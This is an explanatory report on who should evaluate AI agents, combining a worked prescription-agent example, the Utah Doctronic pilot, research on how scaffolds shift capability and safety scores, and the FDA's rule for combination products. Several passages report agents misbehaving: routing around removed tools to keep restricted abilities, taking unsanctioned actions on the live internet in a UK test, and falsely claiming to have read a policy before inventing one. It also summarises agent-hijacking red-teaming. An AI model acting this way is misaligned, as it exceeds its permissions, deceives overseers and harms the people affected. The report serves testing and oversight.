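# Who Evaluates an AI Agent Built from a Model, Tools and a Scaffold

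## What an AI agent is made of and what there is to evaluate

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal in several steps, using other software. For example, a customer-service agent looks up an order and issues a refund, and a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests and edits again. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five features of agents: they break a goal into smaller tasks, call outside software, carry out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, change something in the world, and adjust to the results. They consider calling outside software the clearest difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

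One company rarely builds every part of an AI agent. An agent is usually built around a foundation model, a large model that one company, the model developer, trains on broad data and supplies for others to build on. The agent's tools are the outside software it can call, such as a search service, a database or a payment system. The scaffold is the code and settings that turn the model into an agent: its instructions (prompts), its memory, its permissions, the loop that keeps it running and the points at which a person must approve something. The model, tools and scaffold together form an agentic system.

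Evaluation means gathering evidence, mostly by testing, about whether a system does its job and what harm it can do. It is fairly obvious who should do this for a product from a single maker, but for an agent, someone has to decide who tests the parts, who tests the whole, and which authority reviews the evidence.

### One request, step by step

Suppose, for example, that a network of clinics wants to renew routine prescriptions automatically. Company A supplies the foundation model, and Company B supplies a tool that looks up drug interactions. Company C writes the scaffold and assembles the product, which makes it the integrator. The clinics are the deployer because they set the permissions and use the agent in their own work.

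The clinics and companies are invented, but a company called Doctronic has run a similar service in Utah since January 2026 under a temporary waiver of state rules. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes that service as an autonomous agent that can renew 192 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had already signed in October 2025, sets out the workflow in some detail, and the invented agent borrows from it.

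A patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks through the clinic's website for another 90 days' supply. Before the model handles the message, the scaffold confirms who the patient is and fetches the existing prescription. In Utah, an outside service checks the patient's identity, the patient uploads a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and the system then searches Surescripts, a source of dispensing records, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

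Next the scaffold assembles a prompt from C's standing instructions, the clinics' rules, the patient's message, any stored notes from earlier visits and a description of the available tools. It sends this prompt to A's model, which only ever returns text. Sometimes the text is a question for the patient. Doctronic's proposal has eight points to cover at this stage, including the exact dose, new side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug is still working.

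Our patient answers that he has been taking Advil for a sore knee. The model then produces a structured text request to look up apixaban and Advil together. The scaffold detects the request, checks that the agent has permission to use the tool, sends the query to B's server, adds B's answer to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle, called the control loop, repeats until the model produces a final recommendation or the loop reaches a limit that C has set.

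If the recommendation is to renew, the scaffold checks it against the approval rules and the clinics' permissions. The permissions specify which drugs the agent may handle, how many days' supply it may authorise, and whether it may write to the pharmacy directly or must leave the order for a clinician. If the rules and permissions allow the renewal, the prescription goes out. The Utah agreement adds a check at the pharmacy, where the pharmacist sees that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

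A configuration is one exact combination of model version, tools, scaffold and permissions. If A offers two versions of its model, B has released three versions of its database, C has four revisions of its prompts and the clinics use two sets of permissions, there are already 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 configurations. Strictly, a test result applies only to the configuration that the tester ran. Researchers have measured how much a model's scores change when only the scaffold changes. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), warns that a model with a strong benchmark score may still fail once a company builds it into a product with its own data, filters and workflows.

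### What each party can see and change

Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in an AI supply chain can typically see and control only the components it manages. For the prescription agent, the division is roughly as follows.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, model developer | Weights, training data, its own test results | Training, model version | C's code, what happened to the patient |
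| Company B, tool supplier | The tool's code and data, the queries that arrive | The database, the format of its answers | Why a query came, what the model made of the answer |
| Company C, integrator | Prompts, logs, each tool call and its result | Prompts, control loop, rules for referring a case to a person | A's training, B's database, later outcomes |
| The clinics, deployer | Real cases, health records, outcomes | Permissions, staff review, whether to use the agent at all | The inner workings of A's, B's and C's parts |

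C sees the most of any single request, because every prompt and tool result passes through its scaffold. Only the clinics find out whether the patient was harmed. Contracts can give the parties more information, for instance by requiring the clinics to report outcomes to C. Publishing the model's weights would help less than expected because, as Neumann and Singh point out, the scaffolding around an open model can remain a black box.

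What the clinics can see also depends on which records they connect, and the Utah pilot has produced a dispute about this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a dispensing record, which shows what a patient collected from the pharmacy, with a full health record, which may also hold laboratory results, blood pressure over time, new diagnoses, allergies and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The Office conceded that the information missing from a dispensing record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their records, not that it require them to. A requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor (about 22 percent of Utah adults on one estimate), and the Office argued that the list of permitted drugs already left out those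 that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That last argument looks weak. The list in the signed agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by a physician, lists it among the medicines that need blood tests for safe use. The article also quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Likewise, C can write a good rule for the invented agent that sends every patient with failing kidneys to a doctor, but the rule will do nothing if the clinics have not given the agent access to laboratory results.

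### A failure that no single part contains

In the earlier lookup of apixaban and Advil, suppose B's database lists drugs only by their generic names. Advil is a brand name for ibuprofen, so the tool finds no match and returns an empty list. It also returns an empty list when it finds both drugs but has no interaction on file. B's manual explains that an empty list can mean either.

The model receives the empty list and writes that there is no interaction. It may well have learned in training that ibuprofen and blood thinners should not be combined, but C's prompt requires it to rely on the lookup and never on its own recall, a sensible precaution against invented medical facts. C's scaffold refers a case to a clinician if the tool reports an interaction or an error, and an empty list is neither. The clinics have allowed the agent to write to the pharmacy directly, so the renewal goes out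 for a patient who is taking both a blood thinner and a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic ask about this class of painkiller before each renewal of apixaban.

Each supplier's part could have passed that supplier's own tests. B's tool gives correct answers for every name in its database. A's model follows instructions and summarises tool results accurately when the results are clear. C's rule fires whenever the tool reports an interaction. To catch the fault, a tester would have to run the whole configuration with the kinds of drug names patients type. There are at least four ways to fix it: B could return a separate code for an unknown name, A could train the model to question empty results, C could refer empty results to a clinician, or the clinics could withdraw the permission to send without review. Any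 of these would work, so each party has some reason to think another should have acted.

This failure is a constructed example, but Singapore AISI does list tools that return unexpected or malformed output, or become unavailable, among the risks of agents. It advises evaluators to reproduce the real tools, memory and filters in the test environment. Neumann and Singh argue more generally that some behaviour appears only when components meet. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot about feeling overwhelmed, a database adds messages about late nights, a classifier reports a crisis, and the exchange ends in a formal report on the employee. This example is also constructed, so it supports the claim that separate tests can miss such failures but doesn't show how often they occur. Neumann and Singh also consider tests of the whole application insufficient, because a tester who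 sees only the finished application may notice that something went wrong without being able to tell which component caused it. Identifying the component would require C's logs, and quite possibly B's.

### Running the tests, answering for the evidence, reviewing it

Evaluating an agent involves three duties that different people can hold. Someone has to run the tests. Someone has to take responsibility for the evidence, vouching that the tests were the right ones, that the results are complete and that they apply to the configuration in use. Someone also has to review the evidence, preferably with the power to reject it.

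For the prescription agent, A and B might each test their own part, C might run the assembled agent on simulated patients, and an outside security firm might try to trick it into approving a forged prescription. C could then sign for the whole file and a health authority could review it. The lead evaluator is the party or authority responsible for the evaluation of the whole agent, even if others run all the tests.

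In Utah, physicians do much of the testing. Under the agreement, they review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. News From The States reported that a third party's red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, had also found potential vulnerabilities. Doctronic is accountable for the evidence, since the agreement makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operation and requires it to report every month. No model developer or tool supplier signed the agreement.

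Utah reviews the Doctronic AI pilot. Medical specialists examined the plan before launch, and the state can change or cancel the pilot, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had asked for a suspension. The state refused, and the board is only advisory. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

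The first results illustrate why the duties are worth keeping apart. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions in the first five months. When the AI recommended renewal, the first physician agreed in 91 percent of cases. The figure rises to 97 percent if a case counts as agreement when either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate, and this is the figure the company has quoted publicly. Both numbers may be accurate. But a company that runs the tests and answers for them also chooses the counting rule, and only a reviewer with access to the individual cases can check what that choice hides.

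Utah has since begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says is the work of ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals under review, there were safety concerns and both physicians disagreed with the AI. The sample is small, since the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September.

A reviewer also needs a standard to judge the results against. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the company must measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no passing threshold. For a second renewal pilot, run by Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce describes explicit thresholds of more than 98 percent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. In October the state went further and launched a new round of health pilots with outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new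 clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

Responsibility for providing evidence about an agent differs from liability for the harm it causes, but a party that avoids liability has less reason to be careful about the evidence. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed striking the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, arguing that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgment.

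American medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A drug-releasing stent and a syringe sold prefilled with a vaccine are combination products under US law, meaning that they combine a drug, a device or a biological product with at least one of the others. Each part, which the law calls a constituent part, would have its own rules and reviewers if sold alone, but the patient receives the parts together and experiences one effect. The FDA has therefore been required since 1990 to put one of its centers in charge of each combination product. The comparison is limited, mainly because a stent does not change after it leaves the factory, whereas A can replace its model overnight.

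## What tests show when the same model is put in a different agent

If a model behaved the same way in every agent, Company C could rely on most of Company A's test results and check only its own code. Researchers can measure how much a model's behavior varies between agents by keeping the model fixed, changing the scaffold or the tools, and rerunning the same tasks. Many of them call the scaffold a "harness". Much of their work uses coding tasks, because a computer can check whether a program does what it should.

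### Task scores and costs

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on fixing faults in real software. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct.

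Changing the agent can appear to make a large difference in a single comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in a coding benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point gap would be large if it came from the scaffold alone, since papers often report gains of 2 to 4 percentage points as real progress between models.

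But agents rarely produce the same results twice, and most of these comparisons rest on one run of each configuration. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three finished coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of their main benchmark, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Rerunning the same configuration also altered 13 percent, while changing the model altered 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve pairwise comparisons.

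The exceptions matter more for evaluation than the averages. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han traced part of the Qwen deficit to long responses. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. A higher limit seemed to help, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Like the empty list in the prescription agent, this fault comes from the pairing of model and scaffold, since each does better in a different pairing.

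Another reason not to apply the 5-point bound to every agent is that all three scaffolds were mature products, whereas Company C may be writing its first. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. They cite another in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in a different one.

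*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also reports a small average effect. Across 642 coding tasks, the choice of task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent. Even the model explains little on this measure, so the scaffold's low figure does not prove that scaffolds are interchangeable. The effect may also have shrunk as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6 to 53.6 percent on coding tasks depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 had a narrower range of 73.2 to 77.6 percent. The second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the effect shrank.

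Coding may also be a favourable case compared with other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 for reproducing scientific papers but 0.151 for web browsing. The web browsing estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. If it is roughly right, a company that used tests in someone else's scaffold to choose a model for its browsing agent could easily choose the wrong one.

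Costs vary more than scores across scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10 percent more to run than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a repository of test results, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1 percent in two scaffolds, at total costs of $111 and $166, and 36.6 percent in a third, at $342.

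### Unsafe actions

An agent's level of risk can change even when its task score doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs with the help of a language model and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the largest controlled experiment on safety scores, with the main design registered in advance. Six models answered questions that test for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers in total. With two of the scaffolds, average safety fell by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate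 copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

The cause was that the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options from the multiple-choice questions when it passed the pieces on. Gringras also found that asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two forms need different scoring methods. So some of the 7.3 points may reflect a change in what the test measured rather than in how safely the model behaves.

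The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. C therefore cannot simply take A's published score and subtract a few points for the scaffold. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. The experiment is limited because the models only answered questions and took no actions, and because Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it.

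The scaffold also affects safety in tests where agents do act. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) covers 51 combinations of 11 models and 5 scaffolds on 212 risky coding tasks. Agents of similar competence differed markedly in safety, and the scaffold's effect depended on the model and the type of risk. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) offers one explanation. GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in the open-source OpenClaw, but it scored lower on safety in Codex because it took many more actions. An integrator that improves its scaffold so the agent completes more tasks may therefore need to repeat the safety tests, even with the same model.

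Governments have also run tests of this kind, some through a ten-member network founded in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). For the network's third joint exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests but involved private data or hidden malicious instructions. On average, the first model passed about 46 percent of the time and the second about 23 percent. The network's earlier exercise tested conversations. Its best results reached about 99 percent, and its weakest category had a higher pass rate than the best category for agents.

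That comparison is weak evidence about scaffolds, even though it looks alarming, because the models and tasks also changed. The pass rate also combines unsafe behavior with incompetence, because in some of the harmless tasks an agent failed whether it leaked data or could not use its tools.

A later exercise by Singapore and South Korea used the same models and scenarios in two set-ups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios, such as handling refunds and registering new employees. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of three unnamed models, for a total of 660 runs. The exercise tested whether the agent could finish routine work, with no attacker involved, without disclosing anything it shouldn't.

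| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 56.9% | 34.5% | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B (large, open) | 35.5% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C (small, open) | 14.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order in both countries, but their scores differed greatly between the two. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding. They can't say how much came from the scaffold alone, because the prompts, servers and simulated users also differed. The scoring also widens the gap, because a single missed condition stops a run from counting as fully safe. The first model met 84 percent of the individual safety conditions in Singapore and 79 percent in Korea. Still, a regulator's impression of an agent built on that model would have depended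 heavily on which of the two results they saw.

### What a test of the whole agent adds

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and identifies five assumptions of component testing that hold less well for agents. The prescription agent illustrates each of them.

Five assumptions that normally hold when testing ordinary software can fail for an agent. The same input can produce different outputs, so the model may ask a patient about side effects in one run and skip the question in the next. The product can fail even when every component is good, as in the apixaban failure. A tester can't always write down the correct output in advance, because an instruction like "refer doubtful cases to a doctor" has no single correct output. Test conditions may not resemble the conditions of use, where patients misspell drug names and B's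 server sometimes goes down. An agent that passed before release can also change afterward with its memory, its tools or its model.

Mirto and colleagues conclude that evaluators should examine an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of steps it takes, under realistic conditions. They consider component tests necessary but insufficient. Their review counts papers without grading the quality of the evidence, so it is better at showing where research is missing than which tests work. The least-studied area is change over time, the main subject of only 14 papers, compared with 105 on behaviour. This gap matters because Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers replace a model without giving notice or changing its name, so Company C could be running a new configuration without knowing it.

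To argue for system tests, Singapore AISI traces one type of error through different products. A model on its own may invent a historical fact. With the same tendency, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund. To judge how serious the wrong refund is, evaluators need to know the company's rules and the agent's permissions. The institute therefore recommends scoring both the result and the steps that led to it, and checking whether the agent did what it claims to have done.

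The exercise with Korea showed why that check matters. An agent received an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy. It reported that it had read the file, then invented a policy and followed it. In the prescription agent, the equivalent would be a renewal whose notes record an interaction check that never took place. Testing B's database wouldn't reveal this, nor would checking only whether the final renewal was medically acceptable. A tester would need to compare the notes with C's log of tool calls.

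On thresholds, Singapore AISI suggests treating some failures as unacceptable at any rate and judging the rest against an earlier version of the system, a similar product or human performance. It also sees a use for component tests after a system test has gone badly, to find out, for instance, whether data escaped through a tool or in the final answer. (Researchers are working on ways to trace a failure to one component.)

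The institute acknowledges that system test results are hard to compare between deployments. Comparing a 98 percent pass rate from C's simulated patients with a 96 percent rate from a competitor's is a poor way to judge which agent is safer. System tests are also expensive to repeat. The invented prescription agent already has 48 configurations, and nobody is likely to run a full set of tests on each one.

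### What still has to be tested on the model

One reason to keep model-level tests is practical. If a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, every agent built on it can probably do so too. It would be wasteful for hundreds of integrators to test for this ability separately, and most would lack the skill. The same could be true of dispositions, such as a willingness to carry out harmful requests.

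The cybersecurity half of the international network's exercise supports this for capabilities. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 practice hacking problems and ten attempts at each. They changed the instructions, or removed the tool for running Python programs or the tools for entering system commands. In the main statistical analysis, none of these changes had a significant effect on success, although raw success rates fell somewhat when a tool was missing.

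The agents had found ways around the restriction. Without the Python tool, they started Python with a system command, and without the command tools, they ran commands from inside Python. This took far more computation. On one benchmark, removing the Python tool multiplied the amount of text processed by 13 for one model and by 120 for the other. Deleting a tool from an agent's list may therefore leave the capability in place, so an integrator who relies on such a restriction should test whether the agent can get around it. The result doesn't show that permissions are useless, because the institutes removed the tools from the scaffold but left the programs installed on the test machine.

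An agent's susceptibility to malicious instructions also seems to depend mostly on the model. Agents read emails, files and web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called agent hijacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings for office work, travel, workplace messaging and banking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time in the office setting. Attacks that American and British testers developed for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks the testers had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, where the agent had different tools and tasks.

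The same tests show that favourable results can mislead. An integrator who saw only the 11 percent success rate for known attacks would have underestimated the risk. CAISI also found that the average attack success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25.

A public competition later extended this evidence to 13 models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Some families of attack worked across both models and scenarios. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Attack success rates differed sharply between models. *ActBench* (2026) reports the same for office agents, with a range of 84.3 percentage points across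 models when the scaffold was fixed. Which model it will build on is therefore about the most useful thing Company C can learn about its hijacking risk.

The evidence on dispositions is more mixed. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks in two scaffolds, and the models refused none of the tasks in either. But for several models, a score for the potential scale of the harm was much higher in OpenClaw than in the other scaffold, rising from 60.7 to 71.0 for GLM-4.5.

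A British test in July 2026 suggests that models differ in their disposition to take unsanctioned action. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Zhang (2026), in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, a news report for Xinhua, adds that the test covered seven models and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Because every run used the same challenge, this concentration suggests that the model was an important part of the cause, although Zhang does not give the number of runs per model.

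Both developers reasonably objected that the conditions were unlike normal use. The testers had allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do. The incident is good evidence that a model can behave this way when safeguards are missing, but a deployer cannot use it to estimate how often an agent with working safeguards would do so.

The experiments suggest that findings that a model is unsafe carry over to an agent better than findings that it is safe. If A finds that its model can break into computers, obeys a certain kind of hidden instruction or agrees to harmful requests, C should assume that its agent will do the same until C has added a safeguard and tested it. If A finds that its model is safe, C can treat this as a reason to choose the model but still has to test the agent, because rates of safe behaviour, the severity of mistakes,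 responses to odd tool results and the cost of a task depend too much on the configuration.

A poor scaffold can hide a dangerous ability that a better one would bring out, so a finding that a model lacks such an ability needs particular care. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a related problem, in which strong and weak models get the same score because the scaffold carries out every critical step itself. A therefore needs to test for dangerous abilities with a capable scaffold and generous tools, even if no customer would use that combination. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires some developers to evaluate their models. C, by contrast, should test with the exact tools, permissions and safeguards that the clinics will have.

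## How the FDA chooses a lead center for combination products

Three FDA centers review medical products. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles drugs, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) handles most devices, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles most biological products, such as vaccines, blood and cell therapies. A stent that releases a drug falls under both CDER and CDRH, so the FDA has to decide which one leads.

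Companies care which center leads because the centers usually have different requirements for bringing a product to market. Schillinger (2005), in *The Office of Combination Products*, describes new drug approval as the FDA's most rigorous, slowest and most expensive review. A drug's maker has to show from human trials that it is safe and works, but the maker of a moderately risky device can often sell it after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one the FDA has already accepted.

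### From an undefined phrase to the 2005 rule

In the Safe Medical Devices Act (*Public Law 101-629*, 1990), Congress required the government to determine the "primary mode of action" of each combination product. If that is the action of a drug, the FDA's drug reviewers have primary jurisdiction, and the same rule applies to devices and biological products. The Act also lets the FDA use any of its other staff to make sure the review is adequate. It gave the agency a year to write procedures but did not define primary mode of action.

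The same Act broadened the definition of a device in 1990. The definition had excluded any product that achieved one of its principal purposes through chemical action in the body. It now excludes only products that achieve their primary purposes that way, so a product can still be a device if its chemical action serves a lesser purpose.

In 1991 the FDA created a procedure for companies to request a formal assignment, and the centers signed agreements dividing up the common types of product. CDRH took devices that contain a drug but work mainly as devices. CDER took delivery devices sold with the drug already inside. The agreements were nonbinding guidance, and companies kept developing products that the agreements didn't cover.

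For more than a decade, a company asking for an assignment had to identify its product's primary mode of action without an official definition of the term. In 2002, Congress ordered the FDA to set up an Office of Combination Products to make assignments promptly and review how the agency made them. The FDA also held two public hearings and a workshop on combination products between May 2002 and July 2003. In its 2004 proposed rule, *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product*, the FDA acknowledged that assignment had "at times appeared to lack transparency". Close cases could depend on subtle distinctions, and two slightly different products could end up in different centers. Companies also tend to ask early in development, when neither they nor the FDA may know which part of the product will contribute most to its effect.

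The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2005) that August and took effect in November. The FDA presented the rule as a written version of its practice since 1990. It had reviewed the vast majority of its earlier assignments and found that the new definition would not have changed them. That is good evidence that the rule continued existing practice, but it doesn't show that the earlier assignments were right.

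### How the FDA reaches an assignment

A mode of action is the way a product achieves its intended therapeutic effect. "Therapeutic" here also covers diagnosing or preventing disease and affecting the body's structure or function.

The FDA first classifies the mode of action of each constituent part. A biological product also meets the legal definition of a drug or a device, and a device also meets the definition of a drug, so the rule tests for each mode of action in order. A part has a biological mode of action if it acts by means of a vaccine, a blood component or something similar. Otherwise, it has a device mode of action if it meets the definition of a device and does not depend on chemical action or metabolism for its primary purposes. Any remaining part that meets the definition of a drug has a drug mode of action. The FDA explained that without this order, it would be hard to identify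 anything but drug actions with certainty.

Next the FDA looks for the product's primary mode of action, which the Federal Register text defines as the mode "expected to make the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects". The FDA considers what the product is for, what each part contributes and for how long, and any data from the company or the scientific literature.

The product then goes to the center that reviews that type of part. The right center is usually obvious, but less so for biological products, because CDER took over some of them from CBER in 2003. In one FDA example, a hepatitis C treatment combines interferon, a biological product, with a drug that makes it work better. The treatment's primary mode of action is biological, but CDER leads because it now reviews interferons.

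Sometimes the FDA can't determine the primary mode of action with "reasonable certainty", which it takes to mean that knowledgeable experts would not be in doubt, given the information available at the time. For these cases, the 2005 rule added two fallback steps. Both were still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Designated agency component*, from the online edition of federal regulations:

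1. The FDA looks for a center that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. The comparison has to be with the product as a whole, not with one of its parts.
2. If no center does, the FDA identifies the most significant questions of safety and effectiveness that the product raises, and picks the center with the most expertise in them.

At the second step, the FDA may consider whether the device has a complex new design or could fail in a way that harms patients. It may ask whether the drug is a new molecule, or one whose effective dose is close to a harmful dose. It may also ask whether one part is routine while another is novel. The FDA can consider other factors too, and can give some more weight than others.

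The main test is based on which part of the product helps the patient most, and the second fallback step on which part is hardest to evaluate, so the two can point to different centers. One commenter asked whether it would matter if the drug in a product was an old generic. The FDA replied that this would not affect the primary mode of action but could count at the second fallback step. So if a familiar device clearly provides most of the benefit, CDRH leads, even if the drug inside it is new and risky.

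### The stent, the contact lens and the spinal cage

The FDA illustrated the rule in the Federal Register with several hypothetical products. The first is a drug-eluting stent, a small tube that holds a coronary artery open after a doctor has widened it. The tube slowly releases a drug that stops new tissue from growing and blocking the artery again.

The stent therefore has a device action and a drug action. The FDA considers the device action, holding the artery open, more important. The drug's role is secondary because it limits a reaction that the stent causes, making the stent safer or more effective than an uncoated one. This makes CDRH the lead center, and the FDA does not need the fallback steps.

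The second product is a contact lens that corrects the wearer's vision and also releases a drug for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Neither action supports the other, since the patient could take the drug without the lens and the lens would correct vision without the drug. The FDA can't determine which contributes more to the overall effect, so it turns to the first fallback step. CDRH regulates lenses and CDER regulates glaucoma drugs, but in the example neither center has handled a combination product that treats both conditions.

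The FDA therefore moves to the second step. It considers the questions about the lens fairly routine. The most significant questions are about the drug's characteristics, manufacturing and performance in patients. CDER leads because it has the most expertise in these questions and has also reviewed other drugs delivered by contact lens.

If another company then submits an identical lens, the FDA stops at the first step and assigns the lens to CDER, because CDER now regulates a similar combination product. The FDA's judgement about which questions were most significant for the first lens therefore sets a precedent, which makes later assignments more predictable but gives the first one a good deal of weight.

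A spinal fusion cage coated with a therapeutic protein combines a device with a biological product. The cage is a permanent implant that keeps the vertebrae apart and steadies the diseased part of the spine, while the protein encourages bone to grow inside the cage. The FDA gives the lead to CDRH because the protein could not hold the spine in position by itself, and because in this example patients can have less pain and a stable spine even if no bone grows in the cage.

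A part can be necessary to a combination product without determining which center leads. In another of the FDA's examples, a company seeds an organ-shaped frame with a patient's own cells so that they will grow into a replacement organ. The frame is necessary, but the cells do most to make the organ function, so CBER leads.

The FDA's other examples include the following.

| Hypothetical product | What decides the assignment | Lead center |
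|---|---|---|
| Implanted disc that releases a cancer drug | Primary mode of action: the drug keeps the tumour from returning | CDER |
| Implant that blocks a tumour's blood supply and releases a cancer drug | Primary mode of action: the blockage is much more effective than the drug | CDRH |
| Spinal implant that releases a painkiller | Second fallback step: the strength, wear and performance of the implant | CDRH |
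| Tampon containing genetically modified bacteria to treat an infection | Second fallback step: the choice, dose and purity of the bacteria | CBER |

The implant that blocks a tumour's blood supply could have a different lead center if the company changed the drug or used the implant for another disease. The FDA notes that the implant's primary mode of action might then be that of a drug, depending on how effective each part was for the new use.

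All these examples are tidier than a real request is likely to be. For the tumour implant, the FDA assumes that data already exist comparing the device alone with the drug alone. A company in early development may have no such data.

### Requesting an assignment

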